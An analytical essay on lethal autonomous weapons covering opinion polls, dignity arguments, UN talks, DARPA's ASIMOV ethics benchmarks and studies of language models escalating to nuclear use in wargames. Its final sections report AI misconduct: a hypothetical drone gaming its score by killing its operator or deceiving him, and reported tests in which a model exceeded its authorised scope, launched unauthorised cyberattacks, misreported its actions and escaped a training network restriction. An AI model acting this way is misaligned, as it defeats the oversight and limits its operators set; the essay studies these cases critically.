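Most people polled oppose lethal autonomous weapons. In December 2018 Ipsos polled people in 26 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and found 61% against the use of these weapons in war and 22% in favour. Majorities opposed them in China, Russia and the United States, although the American majority was small. Galliott and Wyatt (2020) report that two surveys for the same campaign in Australia also found more than half of respondents opposed. They point out that researchers have mostly questioned civilians and assumed that soldiers would be more favourable.

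Poll answers about autonomous weapons depend on what the question mentions. In 2016 Michael Horowitz, who later presented the revised directive as a Pentagon official, published two survey experiments on Americans. Respondents were much more willing to use autonomous weapons if the weapons would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them if other countries were doing so. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to claim that the weapons violated the public conscience. His results also support the worry that voters at home represent foreign civilians poorly.

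A yes-or-no poll doesn't show why people oppose autonomous weapons. In *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2019) tried to identify the values behind that opposition. They questioned 239 employees of the Dutch Ministry of Defence, 149 of them military, and 294 civilians recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone read about a drone guarding a supply convoy near Mosul. A car approaches at high speed, carrying four people and what look like large weapons, and the drone identifies the driver as a known insurgent. It attacks, killing all four and five children playing near the road.

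The researchers varied only the description of the drone. Some participants read that a human operated it, others that it was autonomous, and others that it was autonomous and "weighs the pros and cons" before deciding. Participants then rated nine statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). The table gives the average rating for three of the statements, with a range where the two autonomous versions differed.

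| Statement | Defence staff: human-operated | Defence staff: autonomous | Civilians: human-operated | Civilians: autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drone's actions respect human dignity | 36 | 24–28 | 29 | 31 |
| The drone's actions worry me | 53 | 67–72 | 58 | 66–70 |
| The drone is to blame | 23 | 15–18 | 29 | 49–50 |

Both groups worried more about the autonomous drone. Only the defence staff thought it respected dignity less, although the paper's abstract attributes that view to both groups. The defence staff also trusted it less, scoring it 30 against 41 for the human-operated drone, while the civilians trusted all three versions about equally. This is some evidence against assuming that soldiers like these weapons better than civilians do, but Verdiesen and colleagues warn against comparing the groups directly.

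The blame scores are hard to interpret because someone who blames the operator of a human-operated drone might well disagree that "the drone" is to blame, and the two groups may have understood the word differently. Neither sample was representative (227 of the 239 defence staff were men), and the researchers had not tested whether their questions measured the values they named. They also concede that anxiety is an emotion, not a value. Every version ended with five dead children, so the study cannot show what people would think of an autonomous strike that went well.

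### What opinion can settle

Verdiesen and colleagues define values as what people consider important in life, much as DARPA does. Surveys are a good way to find this out, but a majority can consider the wrong things important. In August 1945, 85% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of using the atomic bomb on Japanese cities. The word "conscience" suggests a judgment that people have thought about and would stand by after hearing the other side, and an answer that changes when the question mentions American troops doesn't seem to be that kind of judgment.

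Polls also reach the wrong people. The Mosul study asked Dutch officials and online workers about a strike in Iraq, but not the families who lived along the road. Even a perfect survey of those families would be little help in choosing the drone's settings. Although people can say whether they want a machine to decide, few could say whether its identification threshold should be 0.9 or 0.99.

Public opinion is more useful for deciding whether to permit a kind of weapon at all. Soldiers and voters who find a weapon repugnant are more likely to keep to a ban, and their governments have less to lose by signing one. In 1995 states banned blinding laser weapons before armies used them on any scale, partly because people found deliberately blinding soldiers abhorrent. Persuading governments to write a treaty, as public conscience did then, is a more reliable route to a ban than asking a court to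 find one in the Martens clause.

### The dignity argument

Many opponents would object to the drone at the bridge no matter what values it followed. In 2023, UN delegates heard that an algorithm might determine what is legal but could "never determine what is ethical", according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. If that is right, no set of values makes it acceptable for a machine to kill people, and searching for the correct set is a mistake.

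Asaro argued in 2012 that killing someone in war is justified only if a person has judged that there is good reason for it. A machine can classify a target correctly, but it does not understand what a death is or weigh reasons for causing one. A killing that results from its calculation is therefore arbitrary, even when a human would have chosen the same target. He compared this with a trial decided by a program. Even if the program always returned the verdict a jury would have reached, it would deny the defendant human consideration of the case.

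Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued from the victim's side. In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, he asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they saved lives on average. He later wrote that a machine treats its victims as targets and not as whole human beings. The person it targets cannot appeal to the humanity of anyone on the other side, because no human is deciding whether to spare him.

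One reply is that being killed harms victims more than how the decision is made. Suppose a human pilot would strike the truck at once, as Reed would, while an autonomous drone would wait, as Marsh would. A woman on the road would probably choose the drone. It seems strange to tell her that respect for her dignity requires her to face nearly seven times the risk. Asaro and Heyns could answer that we do not let the police torture suspects even where that would save lives, so some ways of treating people are wrong whatever they achieve. But torture is done to the suspect against his will, and the woman would want the drone. The comparison works better for the fighters in the truck, whom the machine singles out to be killed. If autonomous weapons turn out to kill more civilians, both sides have reason to reject them.

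Another reply is that armies already kill people without considering them as individuals. A gunner who shells a wood kills soldiers he has never seen, and they cannot appeal to him. A landmine can kill whoever steps on it years after it was laid. In 2019 the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey reviewed the arguments and concluded that autonomous weapons offend dignity in several ways, but that other weapons do too, and that opponents should not rely on dignity alone. The Dutch defence staff might agree, since they gave even the human-operated drone only 36 out of 100 for respecting dignity, although the children's deaths probably lowered that score.

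The gunner and Reed differ only in degree. A defender of the argument can say that the gunner decided to fire at that wood at that moment, but Reed also decided to send the drone to that road. The more time and freedom of choice the machine has after launch, the less its victims' deaths reflect anybody's judgment about them. That is a good reason for an army to keep a person in the decision wherever few lives would be lost by doing so, especially when the targets are people. It is a weak reason to ban an interceptor that shoots down missiles. It probably doesn't justify banning a weapon that would save many civilians, unless the people whose lives are at stake value dignity more than survival.

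### What the major powers want

The United States and Russia both oppose new binding rules and say existing law is enough, according to a March 2026 Reuters report carried by ThePrint. American diplomats have argued that autonomy can spare civilians by making weapons more precise, and that a treaty might prevent this. They prefer the phrase "human judgment" to "human control", in line with the directive. Russia accepts that people should control the weapons but says each state should decide how.

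China has sounded more willing to accept a ban, but it defines the banned weapons very narrowly. Its 2022 working paper for the talks separates acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones, which are lethal, work without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once they start, attack regardless of conditions or targets, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expected. Hardly any weapon that a competent army would want fits that definition. The drone at the bridge, for example, is lethal, and nobody can recall it without a radio link. But it looks for a particular kind of target and does not rewrite its own software, so China's ban would not cover it.

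Most other governments want binding rules. In October 2026, 163 states voted in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, but China did not, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). In 2024 the full Assembly had voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations, and the United States was not among the opponents. A year later the committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). That resolution asked only for experts to finish their work with a view to future negotiations, a weaker demand than the one in 2026.

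Such resolutions are not binding. They are better evidence of public conscience than a single poll, since 163 governments have had years to consider the issue, but a government's vote may reflect its lack of these weapons more than its citizens' morals. Ukraine is an exception because it is fighting a war with drones and still backed a binding protocol, or was at least ready to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

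### Two more years in Geneva

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, even one that most of them support. By September 2026, 70 of them, a majority, supported negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

The parties met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference from 16 November, and the talks overran into the early morning of the 21st. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed beforehand that negotiations on rules begin. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots'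 pact* reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

The Turkish news site Anews reports that government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form. It could become a binding protocol or non-binding guidance. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, while Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

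The campaigners have reason to be disappointed, since the United States and Russia can block a binding protocol in 2028 as easily as in 2026. States that want one could negotiate elsewhere, such as in the General Assembly, where nobody has a veto. Governments took a similar route with anti-personnel landmines in 1997, after the convention had produced a weaker agreement. More than 160 states have joined the resulting ban, but the United States, Russia and China have not. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise bind mostly the states least likely to build them.

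### Values for everyone

The experts start from a report they adopted in early September. It affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and it includes restrictions on weapons that cannot comply. An earlier draft went further. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), it prohibited using a weapon whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires, and it required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

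Those four words are gone, along with a reference to ethical considerations and the references to design and development. Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. Losing the reference to ethics may matter least, because it would have been hard to enforce. The other cuts affect whether anyone can check a weapon's values. If nobody can predict the drone's behaviour before launch or trace it afterwards, a commander cannot show that his judgment controlled it. And a text that does not cover development applies only after developers have built in the weapon's values.

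The report also narrows the text from all international law to the law of armed conflict, which leaves out human rights law. This makes little difference for the bridge, but it would matter if a government used the same drone against protesters. The narrowed text would not apply then, because there would be no armed conflict.

The Red Cross wants much firmer limits. In its August working paper, the ICRC asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and for a rule restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature. A tank is military by nature, but the truck at the bridge is an ordinary vehicle that becomes a military target only because of who is in it and where it is going. The drone would have to leave the truck alone, whatever value its commander put on a civilian life, and Reed would have to hold the bridge by other means. The proposal would protect both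 the bystanders and the fighters from autonomous weapons, though soldiers could still attack the fighters.

Under the September text, he could probably still send the drone. He could argue that choosing its task and settings was enough human judgment, though an opponent could reply that nobody can make a judgment about a truck until somebody has detected it. The report doesn't set a numerical weight for a civilian death or a number for how certain the drone must be, so even a binding version could leave Reed and Marsh disagreeing as much as before.

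## Measuring whether a weapon follows its values

No matter who sets the drone's level of caution, someone has to check that the drone follows it. Reed can read *c* on a screen before launch, but a learned system has no such number, and a drone that has one may still miscount the bystanders. Engineers know how to test whether a drone can fly in rain or recognise a tank, but they have much less experience testing how it acts when people are standing next to the tank. The most ambitious attempt to test this so far is ASIMOV, the DARPA programme that supplied the term "military operational values".

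### What ASIMOV builds

DARPA announced the programme in January 2024 and by December had signed contracts with seven organisations: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Saab, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales (DARPA 2024). They are building tests, not weapons or weapon software. Each test has to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how well a given weapon handles it.

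DARPA borrows three terms from software engineering for the parts of a test.

- The reference is the benchmark for a whole class of systems, in this case autonomous weapons. It sets out what to measure and how to score it. DARPA compares it to the sections of the electrical code that apply to a factory.
- An instance is one scenario, such as a truck approaching a bridge with bystanders on the road.
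- An approach is the software under test, such as the program that runs Reed's drone.

A tester who sees only whether the drone fired can't tell a good decision from a lucky one. If the drone holds fire at the bridge, it may have detected the bystanders or it may have missed the truck. DARPA therefore asks for "test ports", which let testers read information from inside the software, such as how it classified the truck, how many bystander deaths it expects and which orders it is applying. Test ports work only if the maker opens at least part of the software to inspection. The contractors have to test their benchmarks on open-source or similarly open programs, but an army that buys a closed product may not get that access.

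The results are autonomy readiness levels, which DARPA models on the technology readiness levels of the 1970s. Those run from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for a system proven in operation. A weapon gets a separate level for each of the Pentagon's five AI principles, so it might reach level 8 for "governable" but only level 5 for "responsible".

- Responsible: people use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for what the AI does.
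- Equitable: the organisation takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology, and others can audit its data and methods.
- Reliable: the system has explicit, well-defined uses, and its makers test it for those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: the system does what its makers intended and can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off if it misbehaves.

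Several of these describe the people around the weapon. For example, DARPA suggests measuring whether the developers took steps to reduce bias, which a simulated flight can't show. None of the five mentions civilians. An army that accepted 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior fighter could satisfy all five if it declared that use openly, tested the weapon for it and kept a working off switch. DARPA partly fills this gap by suggesting that contractors also measure factors such as expected collateral damage and compliance with the no-strike list.

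### Three scores for the benchmark

DARPA also scores the benchmarks themselves, using three metrics.

| Metric | What it measures | DARPA's example | Target, first phase | Target, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of scenarios that the benchmark can assess | 800 of 1,000 scenarios: 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | How often it returns the same, correct level for slightly different versions of a scenario | 30 of 50 versions: 60% | 68% | 95% |
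| Compactness | How far the contractor can cut the number of inputs without losing much | 100 inputs cut to 40: 2.5 | none | not yet set |

A benchmark could do well on all three metrics and still encode the wrong values. Suppose a contractor replaced 100 inputs with the single rule that a strike is ethical if it kills fewer than 1,000 civilians. The benchmark would return a score for every scenario, small changes would almost never alter that score, and its compactness would be 100. Coverage counts only scenarios the benchmark measures "correctly, or without outputting an error", but a program can avoid errors just by running, and the contractor supplies the answers used to judge what is correct. The officials who review the benchmark would surely reject it, but they would need grounds other than these metrics.

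Milder versions of the problem are more likely. Repeatability is useful when the scenario changes in a way that shouldn't matter, as when a tester swaps an infrared sensor for radar. But the result should change when a child steps into the road, and a benchmark that ignored the child would look more repeatable. Rewarding compactness encourages contractors to drop inputs that seldom affect the score. Surrenders are rare, so a contractor might drop the check for them and still keep the required 90% of the coverage achieved in the first phase. This confuses how often an input changes the result with how much it matters, a mistake Akay and colleagues also make when they derive weights from data.

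### What the contractors have published

In December 2024 DARPA promised that the work would be public, although in its original announcement it expected contractors to ask permission before publishing anything. Most contractors have publicly described only plans. CoVar has an $8 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*. It is designing a system called GEARS, which represents a scenario and the commander's intent as a network of linked facts and uses the network to rate ethical difficulty, Space Daily reports. Saab describes "incremental stressing", which it compares to adaptive testing. The Australian team is working with Arizona State University on a project led by Deane-Peter Baker. ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*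 describes the project but gives no results.

DARPA planned two 12-month phases, the second optional, and does not appear to have said publicly whether it went ahead with the second. DARPA's programme page, *ASIMOV*, describes the aims but mentions neither results nor a second phase. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, warned at the start that "we don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

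Kitware and its partners have published the fullest results. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with readiness levels, test ports and the same five principles. The paper acknowledges DARPA funding without naming ASIMOV, but its vocabulary and Kitware's contract make a connection to ASIMOV very likely.

#### A drone that ignored bystanders

Diller and colleagues break the five principles down into 43 attributes, then into 121 values and behaviours, and finally into 135 things that a computer can check in a simulation, such as whether the drone detected a particular vehicle. A language model turns a written scenario into settings for the simulator, and other software generates up to tens of thousands of variations. Testers can also replace the drone's camera software with perfect information about the scene, to rule out perception errors as the cause of a wrong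 choice.

Diller and colleagues tried the benchmark on a small drone that searches an area for targets such as a mobile radar. They ran 215 versions of the scene, varying the drone's direction of approach, how well hidden the target was, and how many civilians were present and how close they stood. The drone was good at telling civilians from enemies and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets with civilians nearby, even in scenes the benchmark rated as easy. They conclude that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

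The failure is unsurprising because the paper's conditions for engaging a target concern how well the drone has seen it, and none concerns bystanders. The demonstration is still useful because it shows that the drone recognised civilians but did not use that information, which a test of recognition or mission success would have missed.

The scoring is less convincing. When the drone passes a check, it earns a score equal to the difficulty of that check's scene, on a scale up to 100. The score for a group of checks is the lowest score the drone earned on any check it passed. A failed check is left out of the group score and only lowers a separate number called confidence, the share of checks passed. In the paper's worked example, three checks have difficulties of 30, 50 and 80.

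| | Check at 30 | Check at 50 | Check at 80 | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | passed | passed | passed | 30 | 100% |
| Fails the easiest check | failed | passed | passed | 50 | 67% |

The worse drone gets the higher score. Diller and colleagues acknowledge this and defend it as a way to track successes and failures separately, which is reasonable for an engineer who reads both figures. But DARPA wants readiness levels to become a common language, and a general or a salesman is likely to quote the level alone. Confidence can also mislead. If all 135 checks counted equally, a drone that failed only the check for recognising surrender would still have 99% confidence.

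Browne and Bailey's proposal for judging military AI avoids this problem. It requires a system to reach a minimum on each of five criteria, one of which is alignment, before anyone deploys it. Good target detection then can't make up for a failure on bystanders. Browne and Bailey admit that measuring alignment is "partly a normative judgment", since somebody has to decide how much is enough.

The benchmark's measure of ethical difficulty partly reflects how hard objects are to see. In the example for detecting vehicles, it depends on the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude, none of which makes it harder to decide whether to fire. DARPA had said that it wanted to learn how weapons reason about hard situations more than how well they detect objects. On those four factors alone, the bridge at noon on a clear day would count as an easy case. Users can also adjust the tables that convert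 such factors into difficulty, so an army that wanted a higher level could rate drizzle as very difficult.

Diller and colleagues add that building the list of checks takes a lot of expert labour, and that a simulation can't measure whether a kill switch works or whether the hardware resists tampering. A simulation can therefore only partly test the "governable" principle.

### Who decides the right answer?

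In the bystander test, the correct response was to leave a target unmarked if it was near civilians. That standard is stricter than the proportionality rule, and someone had to decide what distance counted as near, as with the cemetery in Arkin's simulation.

Under ASIMOV, the contractors propose the answers, and a government team from DARPA, the armed services and the Pentagon's testing community evaluates the benchmarks. Critics object that some of the contractors make weapons. A philosopher from a rejected team told The New Republic that paying Raytheon, now part of RTX, to work out the ethics of AI weapons sounded like a headline from the satirical paper *The Onion*. Peter Asaro, the philosopher who thinks such weapons may be illegal, was less surprised, because in his view contractors decide the ethics of their weapons anyway. That is a good reason to write the answers down, where others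 can criticise them. There is still a conflict of interest, because a company that writes the test also knows how to pass it. The government could reduce the problem by keeping the final scenarios secret from anyone who sells weapons.

DARPA also planned an outside group to advise on ethical, legal and social questions. The group can comment on the scenarios, on how the contractors break down the five principles, and on how the tested software behaved. It might notice a missing scenario, or persuade a contractor to add a sixth principle, which the announcement allows. But DARPA promises only to review the group's input. The announcement gives the group no vote, veto or right to publish its objections. If the group thought Reed's choice at the bridge was indefensible and the government team disagreed, the government team's judgment would prevail.

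Asaro's deeper objection is that ethics isn't quantitative and that people develop moral character by making poor decisions and learning from them. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, told the same magazine that the programme does not assume a computer can capture ethics, and that it would be useful to find out more definitively whether one can.

Some useful measurements don't require anyone to settle this. One is to add bystanders to the simulated road until the drone's choice changes, which works on a drone with a stored *c* as well as on a learned one. If *b* is the number of bystanders whom an immediate strike would kill on average, the drone should switch from striking to waiting when the two options score the same:

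9 − (*b* + 0.4) × *c* = 5.4 − 0.36*c*, which gives *c* = 3.6 / (*b* + 0.04).

With Reed's setting of 1, the drone should switch at about 3.6 bystanders, and with Marsh's setting of 5, at about 0.7. If it switches at 1, it is acting as if *c* were about 3.5, regardless of the setting on the screen. The tester reports this number without calling it right or wrong, and the commander or the legislature can compare it with what they approved. This method seems better for choices on which reasonable commanders disagree, while a pass mark makes more sense for clear rules, such as not shooting someone who has surrendered.

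### Are the five principles still American policy?

The five principles are probably still official policy. The 2023 directive requires autonomous weapons that use AI to be consistent with them, and no public document appears to have withdrawn them. Diller and colleagues were still building on them in May 2026. But the Pentagon was rewriting its policies on AI weapons in July, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon*, and President Trump's June memorandum uses other terms, such as steerability. Human Rights Watch argues in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's two limits shows it is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That is a prediction, since the Pentagon could reject a supplier's limits and keep its own.

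If the Pentagon dropped the principles, most of the underlying checks would still work, because testers can check whether a drone marks targets near bystanders under any list of principles. But an army would lose an official reason to run them.

### Language models in nuclear crises

ASIMOV concerns single attacks, but other researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary governments or asked them to advise leaders of such governments. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations in wargames. According to the summary of that study in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated suddenly and in no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, but three studies from 2026 used newer ones.

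#### Payne's games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. On every turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows how often each model reached three of the higher levels of escalation.

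| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages in the last column match 14 appearances per model, counting a model's game against itself as two, so 14% is two cases and 7% is one. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. In both of GPT-5.2's cases, the model had chosen a less severe action, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to all-out war. Some of the paper's footnotes describe these outcomes as the model's own choices.

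Deadlines made a large difference to GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons 17% of the time and never won, but in games with one, it used them every time and won 75%. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, because each scenario either always had a deadline or never did. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing.

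These figures may not reflect the models' own views on nuclear war. Payne gave the leaders personalities and told the models that one leader was unpredictable, so some of the recklessness came from the instructions. The games also had winners and losers, which encourages a model to play to win. Because models played every side, the results can't show whether people under the same rules would have been more restrained. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

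#### The same question in Japanese

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country with nuclear weapons on a single decision, whether to launch them against a country that has none and can't retaliate. The armed country's leaders expect to win, and launching always guarantees victory. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike.

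Five of the nine models launched in most runs under every condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched less readily. When its side was already winning and had no need to launch, it launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In Japanese it often mentioned moral costs and lost lives, although the prompt did not. In the same situation, Gemini Pro 3.1's launch rate fell from 53% in English to 13% in Japanese.

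Touchent then added an instruction to Claude's English prompt to write out all its analysis in a given language. Claude launched in 40% of runs without the instruction, 37% when told to write its analysis in Japanese, and 93% when told to write it in English. This matters for the design of test ports, because asking a language model to write out its reasoning may change the decision the tester wants to observe.

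Launching was not clearly a failure in every case. When it was the only way to win, a model with intent alignment would have launched, while one with value alignment would probably have refused. Launching when victory was already certain is hard to defend on either standard, because it killed people for almost no gain.

#### Answers that change from run to run

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked eight models about 151 scenarios, varying which real country was taking advice. They put each of the resulting 9,514 prompts to every model five times, for about 380,000 answers. Half of the scenarios concerned escalation in a crisis, and the rest concerned building, stopping or limiting nuclear weapons.

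In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. The models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be justified, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

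The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no correct answers or human answers to compare with the models' answers. They also gave the models only a few fixed options. When they repeated a sample of prompts with "none of the above" as an extra option, models chose it in 19% of answers to escalation prompts and 39% of answers to the others.

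All three studies used GPT-5.2, which makes it possible to compare them.

| Study | What the model had to do | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Make one move in a game that a launch always wins | 93–100% of runs |
| Payne | Lead a country through a crisis of many turns | 64% of appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues | Pick one of five courses of action for a real country | under 2% of answers |

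The percentages count different things, so the gaps between them are not exact, but they are far too large for differences in counting to explain. GPT-5.2's willingness to use nuclear weapons depends on whether the researcher gives it orders to win, a deadline or an enemy who can hit back, so it has no fixed level that a test could discover.

### What a simulation can show about a weapon

These studies are not about drones, and a model's advice to a fictional president is poor evidence of how a weapon would decide whether to attack a truck. Their methods apply to weapons better than their results do. Testers should repeat each scenario, reword the order without changing its meaning, and vary details that should not affect the decision.

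A simulation is better at revealing faults than at ruling them out. If a drone marks targets near bystanders in a simple simulated scene, the army has reason to expect the same outside the simulation. But after *n* independent runs without a fault, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3 / *n*, at the usual 95% confidence. After 215 clean runs, the rate could still be 1.4%, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. A simulator can manage that many, but the result holds only for scenes like the ones it generated. An enemy will look for other scenes, and a learned system may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Drinkall calls benchmarks necessary but insufficient for responsible deployment, partly because they can't predict everything a model will do in the real world.

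Simulations are also good for comparing two systems, or two versions of the same one, under identical conditions. An army that updates the drone's software could run the old and new versions on the same thousand simulated roads and see whether the new one strikes sooner. The army could detect that the drone had become less cautious without knowing how often such roads occur in war.

Suppose the drone at the bridge has Marsh's setting and should therefore wait, but strikes at once in one run out of ten. Its expected civilian deaths are 0.9 × 0.36 + 0.1 × 2.4, or about 0.56, over 50% more than the 0.36 she approved. A tester would miss the fault 90% of the time with one run and 59% of the time with five, the number that Jensen and colleagues used. The tester needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

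The tester should then repeat the runs with a reworded order. If the drone waits when Marsh writes "hold the bridge" but strikes when she writes "hold the bridge tonight", even though the bridge matters equally in both cases, then adding "tonight" has lowered *c* without her signature.

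## How aligning a weapon differs from aligning AI in general

A drone that becomes less cautious because its order contains the word "tonight" has a fault that any AI system could have. Developers of civilian AI also find that a system can follow what they wrote without doing what they meant, and much of alignment research tries to prevent this. The problem is harder for a weapon, partly because it is meant to hurt people.

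### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known military example of the shared problem is a story that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told at a London conference in May 2023. In it, a drone in simulated training earned points by destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but its human operator sometimes told it to leave one alone. The drone killed the operator because he was keeping it from earning points. When the trainers began to deduct points for killing him, it destroyed the communications tower that relayed his orders.

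Nobody ran this simulation. After the story spread, Hamilton said he had misspoken and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military, according to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023). The Air Force said it had never conducted such a test.

The story still illustrates how a score can go wrong. Suppose the drone gets 10 points per missile site, and the operator forbids 3 attacks in 10. Over ten sites, it earns 70 points if it obeys him and 100 if it kills him, a gain of 30. A penalty of 50 points for killing him would protect him on that mission, but not on one with twenty sites, where the drone would gain 60. The penalty would never protect the communications tower, because it applies only to killing the operator. The trainers could instead award points only for attacks that the operator approved, and the drone would then need him alive.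 But it could still gain by getting him to approve more attacks, for example by sending him pictures that leave out a nearby school.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's AI centre, told DefenseScoop that he didn't think the events could have happened as Hamilton described them. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on policies for autonomous systems, said that machines trained by trial and error rarely understand their situation and then turn on their controller. More often they take directions literally or exploit a flaw in the scoring. One program learned to pause Tetris before the last brick fell, so that it never lost. This is a fair objection to the headlines about a killer drone, but the imaginary drone could learn to attack the tower with no more understanding than the Tetris program had, if it hit the tower by chance during training and scored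 better afterwards.

### Models that exceed their orders

Real models also go beyond what people have authorised. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in some internal tests the model carried on without asking permission, relied on outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done.

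The same model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Armies want this combination when they ask subordinates for disciplined initiative. A machine should find a way around a fallen tree, but not around a cap on civilian deaths.

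An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, came closer to Hamilton's story in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, it completed an unauthorised attack through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs it attacked even though its instructions prohibited anything not listed as in scope. It sometimes recognised that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

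These are failures of intent alignment, because the people giving the instructions wanted the task done within limits and the model exceeded those limits while doing it. The results come from one company's models and software tasks, so they are a poor guide to how often a weapon would exceed its orders. But OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to make its models follow instructions and could not yet do so reliably.

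Stopping a model can also take longer than the time available to stop a weapon. At the bridge, the drone's longest option takes 90 seconds. On 20 September a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to have no internet access during training, got around the restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

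### When harm is the purpose

Even a perfectly obedient weapon would need different values from a chatbot. Many developers want their assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless. A weapon should help its commander and hinder the enemy. It should report honestly to its own side but may deceive the enemy, since the law of armed conflict permits ruses such as decoys and false radio traffic. It cannot be harmless. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, proposes as a rough condition for any acceptable AI that it should not act against human interests, but a weapon that works as designed acts against the enemy's interests.

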